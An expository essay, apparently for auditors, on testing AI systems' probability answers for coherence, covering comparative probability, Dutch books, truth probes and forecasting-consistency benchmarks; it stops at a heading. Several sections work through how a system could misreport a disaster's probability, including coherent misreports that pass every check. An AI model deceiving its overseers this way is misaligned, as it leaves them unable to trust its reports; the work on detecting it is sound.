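The theory starts with numerical probabilities. *Locally additive comparative probabilities* (Coletti and Scozzafava, 2001) calls a list of stated conditional probabilities coherent if someone could extend it to a full conditional probability, covering every event and every possible condition built from the same atoms. The paper also gives an equivalent definition in terms of bets, which goes back to de Finetti. A bet on A given B stands only if B happens, and otherwise the bettor gets the money back. The stated probabilities are coherent exactly when no combination of such bets loses money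 in every case where at least one of them stands.

To test the numbers, the auditor gives an unknown weight to each atom in which at least one of the conditions holds. If the model assigns probability 0.3 to A given B, the weight of "A and B" must be 0.3 times the weight of B. The list is incoherent if these equations have no solution with non-negative weights that add up to one. If there is a solution, only conditions that have zero weight in every solution need a further test.

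Veronica Biazzo, Gilio and Giuseppe Sanfilippo apply the same idea to rankings in the proceedings of WUPES's *6th Workshop on Uncertainty Processing* (2003). They call a ranking coherent if at least one coherent set of numbers agrees with it. However, agreement only requires a lower-ranked item to be "at most as likely" as a higher-ranked one, which allows ties. Suppose a model ranks the Moon settlement lowest with no condition, higher given a landing and highest given no landing. No distribution produces that strict order, but one that makes all three probabilities equal satisfies the definition. The auditor should therefore require a strict inequality whenever a system ranks one thing as strictly likelier than another.

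The WUPES paper also helps auditors identify lists of questions for which every possible ranking is coherent. This happens when each question has an atom in which its event happens, none of the other events on the list happens, and all the conditions hold. Any set of logically unrelated claims has this property, so an auditor learns nothing about a model's coherence from how it ranks them. The paper shows that the same can be true of questions that look related. If A, B, C and G are logically independent, a model can coherently rank "A given B", "G given B" and "A and B, given C" in any order.

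Questions with mutually exclusive conditions do not constrain each other either. The probability of a settlement given a landing can take any value, whatever its probability given no landing. The auditor has to add a question that connects the two, most obviously how likely a settlement is with no condition.

### Six checks and their proofs

An auditor can test many lists by hand with a few rules. The proofs below assume that every condition has positive probability.

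- The probability of A lies between P(A | B) and P(A | not B). Proof: P(A) = P(B) × P(A | B) + P(not B) × P(A | not B), which is a weighted average.
- B raises the probability of A exactly when A raises the probability of B. Proof: both statements amount to P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B).
- A given B is at least as likely as "A and B". Proof: P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), and P(B) is at most one.
- Under any condition, a conjunction ranks no higher than either of its parts. Proof: every atom in which A, B and C all hold is also an atom in which A and B hold, so P(A and C | B) ≤ P(A | B).
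- If A | B ≽ X | Y and C | (A and B) ≽ Z | (X and Y), then (A and C) | B ≽ (X and Z) | Y. Proof: P(A and C | B) = P(A | B) × P(C | A and B), the same holds for the other chain, and each factor on the left is at least as large as its partner.
- If A implies B, then C | A ≽ X | A exactly when (A and C) | B ≽ (A and X) | B. Proof: multiply P(C | A) and P(X | A) by P(A | B).

The symmetry between A and B in the second rule is easy to get wrong. If a Mars landing makes a Moon settlement more likely, a settlement must also make a landing more likely. The second direction may seem less obvious, because a landing could help a settlement by raising interest in space. In the distribution used earlier for these events, a landing raises the probability of a settlement from 0.3 to 0.4, and a settlement raises the probability of a landing from 0.5 to 0.67.

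The rule about conjunctions is worth testing even though it looks simple. Ibeling and colleagues note overwhelming evidence, going back to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, that people often break even the most basic rules of comparative probability, including the rule that an event is at least as likely as anything that implies it.

Koopman's composition rule covers chains of events. Suppose a model thinks a crewed mission to Mars is more likely to launch this century than one to Venus, and that the Mars mission, if it launches, is more likely to return safely than the Venus mission is if that one launches. Then the model must also rank a launch and safe return as more likely for Mars. Domotor's multiplicative axiom adds that the steps can be matched in either order. If a Mars launch is at least as likely as a safe return from Venus given a launch, and a safe return from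 Mars given a launch is at least as likely as a Venus launch, then a launch and safe return must be at least as likely for Mars as for Venus.

The rule about a shared condition, which Suppes and Zanotti introduced as an axiom, lets the auditor replace a comparison of conditional probabilities with a comparison of unconditional ones. Comparing two events given a Mars landing is equivalent to comparing "a landing and the first event" with "a landing and the second event". If a model ranks the events differently in these two forms, its answers are incoherent.

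Conditional questions can also test ratios of probabilities, which ordinary comparisons of events test only indirectly. Suppose again that exactly one of several countries will be the first to land people on Mars, and let a, b, c and d stand for wins by four different countries. If a model ranks P(a | a or b) above P(c | c or d), it must also rank P(a | a or c) above P(b | b or d), because both comparisons reduce to P(a) × P(d) > P(b) × P(c).

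### An example with one false answer

Let D be a disaster before 2100, and let E be an event that would make it likelier, such as the collapse of a safety treaty. A system's honest probabilities are:

- P(D) = 0.08
- P(E) = 0.2
- P(D | E) = 0.20
- P(D | not E) = 0.05

These probabilities are coherent, since 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.08. Now suppose the system gives a *selective misreport*, playing down the disaster when someone asks about it directly but answering the other questions honestly.

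If the system reports 0.02 for D, the auditor can detect the problem from the ranks alone. D now ranks below both "D given E" and "D given not E", but its probability is a weighted average of theirs and so cannot be lower than both. If the system reports 0.06, the ranks don't reveal the problem, because D still lies between the two conditional probabilities and the order is the same as in the honest distribution.

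Adding more comparisons about D and E would not detect a change in D's reported probability from 0.08 to 0.06. The change leaves D's rank the same, because the highest conditional probability below 0.08 that one can build from these two events is 0.05. For the four original questions, any reported probability for D strictly between 0.05 and 0.20 passes the ordinal check.

A numerical check catches both false reports, because the honest answers to the other questions imply a probability of exactly 0.08 for D. Bets show why this check catches more. Suppose the system reports 0.02 and will buy or sell tickets worth $1 at its stated probabilities. A bettor buys a ticket on D for 2 cents, sells a ticket on "D given E" for 20 cents and sells one on "D given not E" for 5 cents. One of the conditional bets is always refunded, and the other pays out exactly when the ticket on D does, so the bettor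 gains 18 cents if E happens and 3 cents if it doesn't.

With a report of 0.06, the same bets gain 14 cents if E happens but lose 1 cent if it doesn't. To guarantee a profit, the bettor also has to sell 0.15 of a ticket on E, which brings in 3 cents and costs 15 cents if E happens. The profit is then 2 cents in either case, which is the difference between the reported 6% and the implied 8%. A ranking of the four answers reveals neither the size of this extra bet, which is the difference between the two conditional probabilities, nor the price of the ticket, which is the system's stated P(E) and determines whether the bets make a profit.

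In the numerical check, a gap of two percentage points may be only noise, and an honest system that reported the square of each probability would fail. That system would pass the ordinal check, but so would the dishonest system that reports 0.06.

### Choosing better questions

The auditor can catch smaller lies by asking about another event. Let F be an event that changes the disaster's probability only slightly, such as a long recession, with P(F) = 0.2, P(D | F) = 0.12 and P(D | not F) = 0.07. These values also imply P(D) = 0.08, since 0.2 × 0.12 + 0.8 × 0.07 = 0.08. An honest ranking must now place P(D) between 0.07 and 0.12, as well as between 0.05 and 0.20. False reports between 0.07 and 0.12 still go undetected, but the auditor now catches the report of 0.06.

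| Reported P(D) | Ranks with E only | Ranks with E and F | Gap found by the numerical check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Incoherent | Incoherent | 0.06 |
| 0.06 | Coherent | Incoherent | 0.02 |
| 0.075 | Coherent | Coherent | 0.005 |

It may seem surprising that the weaker influence makes the better test. The reason is that the room for understating D without changing the order is

P(D) − P(D | not E) = P(E) × [P(D | E) − P(D | not E)]

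This is 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03 for E and 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 for F. The room for overstating D uses P(not E) instead of P(E), so it is 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12 for E and 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for F.

To catch a system that understates a danger, the auditor should therefore look for events that would make the danger more likely but are either rare or have little effect on it. A rare event can be a good choice even if its effect is large. Suppose G has a probability of 0.01 and would raise the probability of D to 0.5. Then P(D | not G) is about 0.076, and the system can lower its probability for D only slightly before it falls below that value. To catch a system that overstates a danger, the auditor needs rare events that would make the danger less likely. With several events, the undetected band runs from the highest of their lower limits to the lowest of their upper limits.

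The most obvious question, about a common and important risk factor, is a poor choice here because, on its own, it leaves a wide range of probabilities within which the system can lie undetected.

Narrow bands make ranking errors more likely. With G, the system must distinguish 8% from 7.6%, and an honest system with slightly noisy answers will often get that order wrong. Repeating each question helps if the errors are random, but not if the system always rounds both answers to 8%. An auditor probably does best with several events that leave gaps somewhat larger than the noise.

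A lie about a conditional probability can be even harder to detect. Suppose the system is honest about D but lowers its answer for "D given E" from 0.20 to 0.09. P(D) still lies between P(D | E) and P(D | not E), so the answers still obey the averaging rule. To test for such a lie, the auditor can split the condition and ask for P(D | E and F) and P(D | E and not F). By the same averaging argument, the reported P(D | E) must lie between these two values.

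All these calculations assume that only one answer is false. A system that also lowers its related answers can keep the whole list coherent.

### Why conditions make the computation harder

When the two probabilities in a comparison share a condition, the test is no harder than it is for ordinary events. Multiplying both sides of P(A | B) ≥ P(C | B) by P(B) gives P(A and B) ≥ P(C and B), which involves only sums of atom probabilities. If every comparison on the list has this form, the auditor can use the linear program described earlier.

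With different conditions, each side becomes a product of two unknown sums, as in Domotor's translation. The inequality is then quadratic in the atom probabilities. Some contradictions are still easy to find. If a system ranks D below both "D given E" and "D given not E", its answers imply

- P(D and E) > P(D) × P(E)
- P(D and not E) > P(D) × P(not E)

Adding these up gives P(D) > P(D), because P(E) and P(not E) sum to one. But a proof of incoherence may also have to multiply comparisons together. Ibeling and colleagues use a theorem from algebra, the Positivstellensatz, which guarantees that a proof using addition and multiplication exists whenever no distribution fits the ranking.

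Linear programming also relies on the average of any two solutions being a solution, which quadratic inequalities do not guarantee. If two distributions satisfy a list of ordinary comparisons, their average does too, but this can fail for conditional comparisons. Suppose A and B are independent in two distributions, with P(A) = 0.9 and P(B) = 0.1 in the first and P(A) = 0.1 and P(B) = 0.9 in the second. Both satisfy A | B ≽ A, because independence makes the two sides equal. In their average, P(A) and P(B) are both 0.5 but P(A and B) is 0.09, so P(A | B) is 0.18 and the comparison fails.

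A few conditional comparisons can force a probability to be an irrational number, which ordinary comparisons never do. In an example from Ibeling and colleagues, "A and B" is exactly as likely as its negation, so it has probability 1/2. "A given B" is as likely as B, so 1/2 divided by P(B) equals P(B). The only solution is P(B) = 1/√2, or about 0.707.

*Deciding Koopman's qualitative probability* (Mundici, 2021) gives a procedure that determines whether any finite list of Koopman's comparisons is consistent. A computer can therefore also work out whether a list implies another comparison. The result covers statements of independence too, since "A and B are independent" means that A given B is exactly as likely as A.

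Ibeling and colleagues determined how hard the problem is in the worst case. If the two events in each comparison share a condition, the problem is NP-complete, as it is for ordinary comparisons, whether or not the condition varies between comparisons. If the two events can have different conditions, the problem is complete for the class ∃ℝ, which means it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in the real numbers. Researchers conjecture that this is harder than any problem in NP. The problem remains just as hard if the list contains only judgements about whether one event raises the probability of another and whether two events are equally likely.

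These results show that ranks can be harder to work with than numbers, contrary to the usual intuition. If a system states P(A | B) = 0.3, the auditor gets a linear equation, because 0.3 is known. If it says only that A given B is more likely than C given D, the auditor has to find out whether suitable numbers exist. Ibeling and colleagues similarly point out that answers to questions such as "Is A more than twice as likely as B?" are easier to reason about than conditional comparisons, even though the questions sound more numerical.

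The worst case need not matter for small audits. D, E and F create only eight atoms. If the auditor picks trial values for P(E) and P(F), every comparison among P(D), P(D|E), P(D|not E), P(D|F) and P(D|not F) becomes linear. A computer can then run the linear program for all 9,801 combinations of whole percentages from 1% to 99%. If any run finds a distribution that fits the answers, they are coherent. If none does, the answers are probably incoherent, but a solution might lie between the trial values. To be certain, the auditor needs an exact procedure or a short proof from rules like the six above.

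### Conditions with probability zero

The formula for P(A | B) divides by P(B), so it is undefined when B has probability zero. Domotor, like Suppes and Zanotti, excludes such conditions. Pruss's *The Impossibility of Generating Comparative Probabilities from Primitive Conditional Probabilities* describes an alternative that treats conditional probability as basic. The axioms then include P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | A and C), which requires no division. We can then compare events that have probability zero. For example, a dart thrown at random has probability zero of hitting either the exact centre of a target or the horizontal line through the centre. But given that it hits the line, we can still say that it will almost certainly miss the centre.

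Coletti and Scozzafava handle conditions that have probability zero by using layers of distributions. The first distribution covers all the atoms, the second covers those to which the first gives zero, and so on. To find a probability given some condition, one uses the earliest layer that gives the condition positive probability. In one of their examples, someone who is sure that a tossed coin will not land on its edge can still think that, if it did, heads and tails would be equally likely on the next toss.

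The main danger for an auditor is that a ranking that looks contradictory can be coherent if a condition has probability zero. Suppose a system ranks D equal to "D given not E", and ranks "D given E" above both. By the averaging rule, this is coherent only if E has probability zero. The auditor should ask whether each condition is more likely than an impossible event, and add the answers to the list. If the system ranks E above an impossible event, its three answers about D are incoherent.

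## What a coherent set of answers leaves undetermined

A coherence audit can reveal faults in a set of answers, but it can't show that the answers are good. If a system picks any probability distribution and works out every answer from it, that distribution fits all the answers. The system will pass however many questions the auditor asks, whether the system answers with numbers, ranks or conditional comparisons. By de Finetti's theorem, nobody can make a Dutch book against it either.

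The proof doesn't depend on where Q came from. Q could come from an excellent forecaster, or it could give a 99% chance to something that will never happen. A system could also believe one distribution and answer from another, which produces a *coherent misreport*, a set of answers that all follow from a single distribution but misstate the system's beliefs. If an honest system believes Q and a dishonest one answers from Q without believing it, their answers are identical, so no test that uses only the answers can tell them apart.

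### How far a probability can move without changing the ranks

Ordinal checks have a further weakness, because very different distributions can produce the same ranking. Suppose a hazard will do one of four levels of damage this century: none, minor, serious or catastrophic. A system's honest probabilities are 0.48, 0.28, 0.16 and 0.08, but it answers as if they were 0.495, 0.30, 0.185 and 0.02. The four atoms form 16 events. Leaving out the impossible event, the lower half of the ranking is:

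| Event | Honest | Misreport |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Serious | 0.16 | 0.185 |
| Serious or catastrophic | 0.24 | 0.205 |
| Minor | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Minor or catastrophic | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Minor or serious | 0.44 | 0.485 |
| None | 0.48 | 0.495 |

Both columns rise from top to bottom, and the upper half of the ranking mirrors the lower half, so all 120 comparisons between events have the same result. But the probability of catastrophic damage has fallen to a quarter of its honest value.

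If catastrophic damage has probability x, the ranking requires a probability above x for serious damage, above 2x for minor damage and above 3x for no damage. The four probabilities sum to one, so x must be below 1/7, but it can be arbitrarily close to zero. The ranking is consistent with a 14% chance of catastrophic damage and also with a 0.1% chance.

When a ranking of finitely many events has no ties, the probabilities can always change slightly without changing the ranking. In the honest distribution above, neighbouring events differ in probability by at least 0.04, so changes to the atoms' probabilities that total less than 0.04, counting both increases and decreases, can't reverse any comparison.

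Comparing conditional probabilities narrows the range. If the damage is at least serious, the honest probability that it is catastrophic is 0.08 / 0.24, or about 0.33, which is higher than the 0.28 for minor damage. In the misreport it is 0.02 / 0.205, or about 0.10, which is lower than the 0.30 for minor damage. An auditor who knew the honest order of this pair would notice the reversal. A complete conditional ranking of the honest distribution, with its exact ties, would confine the probability of catastrophe to between 7.9% and 8.1%. That precision depends heavily on the ties, which an auditor can rarely trust because rounding also produces ties.

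Even a complete conditional ranking sometimes leaves a wide range of possible probabilities. An undated philosophy manuscript, *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*, gives the example of three atoms with probabilities 4/8, 3/8 and 1/8. Changing these to 5/10, 4/10 and 1/10 alters no comparison, conditional or unconditional. Both distributions have the form 1/2, 1/2 − x and x, and the order is the same for every x between 0 and 1/6. A system could therefore lower the third probability from 12.5% to 0.1% without changing its answer to any comparison built from these atoms.

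### Reference events

The auditor can close most of this gap by using a *reference event*, an event whose probability is agreed. Suppose one ticket is drawn at random from 100. If a system rates catastrophic damage as more likely than drawing a ticket numbered 1 to 7, but less likely than drawing one numbered 1 to 9, it puts the probability of that damage between 7% and 9%. The auditor can locate any probability to within one percentage point in at most seven comparisons by starting near the middle and halving the range each time. The same method works for conditional probabilities.

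A lottery also works when a system distorts the scale of its probabilities, which is the problem that makes ranks attractive. A system that reports the square of each internal probability turns 8% into 0.64%, but it also reports 0.64% for the chance that one of eight tickets in a 100-ticket lottery wins. Its comparisons between events and tickets remain correct, so the auditor recovers the 8%.

However, the auditor recovers the probability that the system has chosen to report. If the system pretends that the chance of catastrophe is 2%, it will rank catastrophe below a win for one of three tickets. The lottery distinguishes the honest distribution from the misreport in the table, but it doesn't show which one the system believes.

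Measuring belief with equal parts is an old idea. Elliott (2020), in *‘Ramseyfying’ Probabilistic Comparativism*, quotes the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who interpreted believing something "to an extent 2/3" as believing it as strongly as "P or Q" when exactly one of P, Q and R is true and all three seem equally likely. P, Q and R are like the tickets in a three-ticket lottery. Koopman introduced the term *n-scale* of an event for a set of n equally likely, mutually exclusive events that are together as likely as that event. The 100 tickets are a 100-scale of an event that is certain.

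The statistician Leonard Savage built a similar assumption into his 1954 theory of rational choice. For events, his postulate P6 implies that if X is more likely than Y, someone can divide all the possibilities into finitely many pieces so small that adding any one of them to Y still leaves it less likely than X. Repeated coin tosses supply such pieces, since each sequence of 20 tosses has a probability of about one in a million. With P6, only one distribution fits the ranking. But P6 requires infinitely many possibilities, and *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* notes that theorists usually treat it as a convenient simplification, not as a requirement of rationality.

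### Do comparisons fix ratios?

Philosophers disagree about whether comparisons alone can explain what it means to find one thing twice as likely as another. Comparativists think they can, and hold that numerical degrees of belief exist only because of comparisons. They draw an analogy with mass. An object is twice as massive as a brick if it balances two copies of the brick. Likewise, X is twice as likely as Y if X is exactly as likely as "Y or Z", where Z is another event that is exactly as likely as Y and cannot happen together with it.

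Elliott points out that this works only if a single distribution fits the ranking, because any two distributions that fit it disagree about some ratio. In the misreport above, serious damage is about nine times as likely as catastrophic damage, whereas the honest ratio is two. According to Elliott, the philosopher Stefánsson, who defends comparativism, ensures a single distribution with a condition called Continuity. It requires every event ranked above the bottom to be as likely as some combination of equally likely, mutually exclusive events from a finite set.

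*The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* argues that preferences sometimes have to determine the probability ratios that comparisons of likelihood leave open. Suppose an agent gives three atoms probabilities of 4/8, 3/8 and 1/8, and its prizes have values measured in equal units. It will be indifferent between one unit if the first atom occurs and four units if the third does. A second agent, with probabilities of 5/10, 4/10 and 1/10, would need five units on the third atom. The two agents agree on every comparison but trade prizes at different rates, so something besides the comparisons must explain their different ratios.

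A comparativist can reply by adding more structure, such as judgements about which events are independent, or comparisons over a finer set of possibilities. According to the manuscript, this might work, but the comparativist needs an independent reason to think that believers have the extra structure. An auditor has an easier task than the philosophers, because adding a lottery to the questions requires no theory of belief. The system only has to treat the tickets as equally likely, which the auditor can check by asking it to compare them. Bets with unequal prizes would serve the same purpose. Neither method can expose a system that reports probabilities it doesn't believe, because the system can compare tickets and accept bets as if it did.

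### A false distribution that passes every numerical check

In the earlier example of the disaster D and the treaty collapse E, a numerical check catches a system that lowers only its answer for D. The system can still lie without contradicting itself by changing the whole distribution.

One simple method is to multiply the weight of every atom in which D happens by a constant k, then divide all the weights by their new sum so that they again add up to one. The result is a probability distribution, so answers that follow from it must be coherent. Under any condition that doesn't settle D, this multiplies the odds of D, P(D) / P(not D), by k. The honest system's odds are 0.08 / 0.92, so choosing k ≈ 0.235 lowers P(D) to 0.02.

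The table also includes the recession F.

| Probability | Honest | Coherent misreport |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| D given E | 0.20 | 0.055 |
| D given not E | 0.05 | 0.012 |
| E | 0.20 | 0.180 |
| D given F | 0.12 | 0.031 |
| D given not F | 0.07 | 0.017 |
| F | 0.20 | 0.193 |

The auditor can confirm that 0.180 × 0.055 + 0.820 × 0.012 is 0.02, apart from rounding, and that the same calculation with F also gives 0.02. Adding more risk factors doesn't help the auditor, because the system can compute every further answer from the same altered weights.

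An honest system would give these same answers if it had received one more piece of evidence that was about 4.3 times as likely to turn up if D is false as if D is true. The misreport therefore looks just like a reasonable difference of opinion. It also keeps all the honest probabilities that are conditional on D or on its absence. For example, the probability that the treaty collapses is still 0.50 given the disaster and about 0.17 given no disaster. Experiments are needed to find out whether real models can produce misreports this consistent.

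### What resolved questions could reveal

Nobody will score the system's answer on D in time, but the treaty may collapse or survive within a few years. Since the misreport changes P(E) as well, a record of resolved forecasts might provide a clue. The size of the change is

reported P(E) − honest P(E) = [reported P(D) − honest P(D)] × [P(E | D) − P(E | not D)]

Here the distortion lowers the treaty forecast by 0.06 × (0.50 − 0.17), or about 0.02, from 20% to 18%. The outcome of a single treaty provides almost no evidence about which forecast was better. Suppose the system distorts its answers on many similar but independent questions, and its honest forecasts are calibrated. Events it puts at 18% will then happen 20% of the time, and the auditor would need about 1,600 resolved questions for that difference to reach two standard errors.

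The formula also shows which questions are most useful. If E always comes before the disaster and has a 10% chance of occurring if the disaster doesn't happen, an honest system would report a P(E) of 17.2%, and the misreport would lower it to 11.8%. Fewer than 200 resolved questions of that kind would be enough to detect the difference. But an honest system with poor calibration would show the same gap, so the auditor wouldn't know whether the error was deliberate.

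A system that lies more carefully can avoid leaving even this clue. It keeps P(E) at its honest value of 0.20 and divides both conditional probabilities of D by four, which gives 0.05 with the collapse and 0.0125 without it. P(D) is then 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.0125 = 0.02. With any number of resolvable questions, the system can answer all of them honestly and lower the probability of D under every combination of their outcomes, so its record on those questions exactly matches an honest system's.

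This second lie does change P(E | not D), from about 0.17 to 0.19. Some answer of this kind has to change, because if P(E | D) and P(E | not D) differ, they determine P(D) together with P(E):

P(D) = [P(E) − P(E | not D)] / [P(E | D) − P(E | not D)]

The honest values give P(D) = (0.20 − 0.174) / (0.50 − 0.174), or 0.08. An auditor with trustworthy values for all three inputs could calculate P(D) without asking about it. Resolved forecasts can support the value of P(E), but the other two depend on D and would have to come from an independent source. The result is also sensitive to small errors, because raising P(E | not D) by one percentage point lowers the calculated P(D) from 8% to about 5%.

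### The same problem inside the model

If a system's answers may not reveal its beliefs, an alternative is to look for those beliefs inside the model. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method for this called *contrast-consistent search*. It uses a coherence condition, rather than labelled examples of true and false statements, to find the part of a model's internal state that represents truth.

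The method starts with pairs of texts such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes each text, and subtracts the average difference between "Yes" and "No" texts. It then trains a *probe*, a small formula that turns activations into a number between zero and one. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's outputs for the two texts, training minimises the average of

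[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term requires the two numbers to sum to one, as the probabilities of a claim and its negation must. The second term rewards confidence, since otherwise the probe could satisfy the first by answering 0.5 to everything. Burns and colleagues hoped that few features of a model other than its knowledge would fit this pattern.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether a question contains the letter q, gives a probe with zero loss under contrast-consistent search. Let h be 1 for questions with the feature and 0 for the rest. Set the probe's probabilities for the "yes" and "no" versions of each question to p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The consistency term of the loss is zero because the two probabilities sum to one, and the confidence term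 is zero because one of them is always zero.

They also proved a version for probes that give intermediate values, using a corrected formula that treats high and low outputs alike. For any probe and any set of questions, replacing p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ on only those questions reverses the probe's verdict on each of them without changing the score. Choosing the right set can therefore produce any pattern of verdicts at the same score. The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. Which probe training finds depends on what stands out most in the activations.

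The team tested this on language models including the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. In one experiment, the probes were supposed to detect whether film reviews were positive or negative. The researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance level, 50%, and many of the probes learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

More realistic distractions had similar effects. When each prompt included a character's view of a film review ("Alice thinks it is positive"), the probes predicted Alice's view instead of the review's tone. In another test, the examples showed Alice classifying texts correctly except when they were about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the probes then gave Alice's wrong answer for new texts about companies, though the probes differed only in their random starting values. Farquhar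 and colleagues caution that the probes may not track Alice's beliefs. In the film experiment, they might only have detected whether the word for her opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

Alice's opinions are the internal counterpart of a coherent misreport. Farquhar and colleagues expect that further consistency conditions would exclude features as crude as "Banana" but not the beliefs of a simulated person, which can be as consistent as the model's own. Representing what many different groups and people believe helps a model predict text from the internet.

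Later work mostly supports them. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each term of the formula in turn. On five datasets where the full method scored between 87% and 100%, probes trained without the consistency term, which encodes the coherence condition, still scored between 81% and 100%. Without the confidence term, they scored between 60% and 70%. The consistency term therefore contributed little, while the confidence term contributed more because it steers the probe towards directions in which the activations vary most. In cleanly constructed pairs, that is often the direction of truth. The method was unreliable on datasets whose pairs did not isolate a single contrast.

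Contrast-consistent search also needs outside information to tell truth from falsehood, because its formula fits a probe equally well if "true" and "false" are swapped. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements by language models, still includes the method. The benchmark trains the probe without labels, then uses labelled examples to decide which end of the scale means "true".

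*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a repair to the method that groups the text pairs by their most prominent shared features and adjusts the activations within each group, so that those features no longer interfere with the probe. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried this repair in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* and still concluded that none of the methods they tested was reliable. When a character in the prompt endorsed a randomly chosen one of two solutions to a maths problem, most methods' accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points. When the task was to classify political statements as factually correct or incorrect, nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead.

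One of their tests mixed solutions to maths problems with political value judgements, which have no agreed true answer. A good method would have been confident about the maths and uncertain about the politics, but every method they tested was about equally confident about both. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed in practice, because people use these methods when they have no correct answers to check against.

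Other researchers are more optimistic about a different kind of coherence. Internal coherence maximization searches for true-or-false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that methods of this type can improve accuracy because the model's original training already contains information about what is true. The paper proves a worst-case guarantee that is strongest when the model's expectations are close to the process that generates the correct answers. It acknowledges that this doesn't show the method beats its alternatives in typical cases.

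They also ran a small test of deliberate deception, in which GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to hard maths problems and others that were "incorrect but convincing". A much weaker model gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it judged solutions one at a time. But the honest ones scored higher when the researchers measured how much related solutions helped that model predict one another.

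This result doesn't conflict with the proof that any distribution passes, because the test uses the weaker model's knowledge as well as the rules of probability. It can help only where the weaker model has relevant knowledge. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) counted a poem as better if it mentioned the sun, then tested whether internal coherence maximization could identify the preferred poems without being told the rule. The method did no better than random guessing.

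## Tests of the numerical forecasts that language models give

Ordinary language models often fail coherence audits, though a dishonest system could in principle pass any of them. Researchers have measured these failures since 2023, when Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr put one-sentence forecasting questions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. The models contradicted themselves even when asked about a claim and its negation.

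Each check in the framework pairs a logical relation between questions with a condition that the answers should meet. For example, if one question is the negation of another, the probabilities given for the two should add up to one.

Their scores were hard to compare, however, because every check had its own measure, as Paleka and colleagues explain. Most of the measures used only the size of the gap. They therefore treated answers of 50% and 60% for a claim and its negation as no more or less inconsistent than answers of 89% and 1%, since both totals miss 100% by ten points. But an answer of 89% for the claim implies an 11% chance of its negation, which is eleven times the stated 1%. Paleka and Tramèr, with a larger team, published a more systematic set of tests in 2025.

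### Ten checks, and what ranks can test

Paleka and colleagues use ten checks. The last column of the table shows how much of each condition an auditor can still test from the order of the answers alone.

| Check | What the stated probabilities must satisfy | What ranks alone can test |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Nothing |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(B), if A and B mean the same | A and B rank equal |
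| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B), if A implies B | The whole condition |
| And | P(A and B) is at most P(A) and at most P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | "A and B" ranks no higher than A and no higher than B |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least P(A) and at least P(B), and at most P(A) + P(B) | "A or B" ranks no lower than A and no lower than B |
| AndOr | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | A and B both rank between "A and B" and "A or B" |
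| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | "A or B" ranks no lower than either part |
| Cond | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | "A and B" ranks no higher than A or than "B given A" |
| CondCond | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | "A and B and C" ranks no higher than any of the three factors |
| ExpEvidence | P(A) is the average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B), weighted by P(B) and P(not B) | A ranks between "A given B" and "A given not B" |

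Only the consequence and paraphrase checks can be applied in full using just the rank order of the probabilities. The paraphrase check is of little practical use in this form, because it requires paraphrases to receive exactly equal probabilities, and a difference of one percentage point is enough to fail it.

With only a rank order, the conjunction check still has its upper limit but not its lower one, P(A) + P(B) − 1. An auditor who asks more questions can test a related rule. If A ranks above "not B", then "A and B" must rank above "neither A nor B", because the outcome "A but not B" is part of both A and "not B" and so doesn't affect which is more probable.

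Ranking A against "not A" cannot reveal incoherence, because either order is coherent. Including a fair coin flip in the ranking allows a coarse check. The ranking is incoherent if it places A and "not A" both above heads or both below it.

The conditional check is weak when it uses only the rank order of the probabilities. Suppose a model gives 60% to A, 50% to "B given A" and 10% to "A and B". The third number should be 30%, the product of the first two, but the ranking is still coherent because "A and B" ranks lowest.

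These limits apply to each small group of answers on its own. Combining several groups into one list creates more ways for the ranks to contradict each other, as in the example of the five countries racing to Mars.

### How the researchers built the questions

Paleka and colleagues took 242 ordinary forecasting questions from the sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated another 2,621 from news articles. All of the questions were about events from the summer of 2024 whose outcomes were known by the time of the study. GPT-4o then combined them into the groups, or tuples, that each check requires, and wrote full criteria for deciding every new question.

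Combining questions at random produces absurd ones, such as whether SpaceX will be worth $200 billion given that Sri Lanka's rice production grows by 40%. A language model therefore scored 2,000 candidate combinations for relevance, and the researchers kept the best 200 for each check. Another model call rejected combinations whose wording didn't match the intended logic, for instance when some outcomes satisfied neither a question nor its supposed negation. Because a language model did this checking, it may have missed some faulty combinations, which could make coherent answers look incoherent.

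Each forecaster answered every question in a separate call, with no view of its other answers. Most forecasters worked through 500 tuples per check.

### Scoring a contradiction

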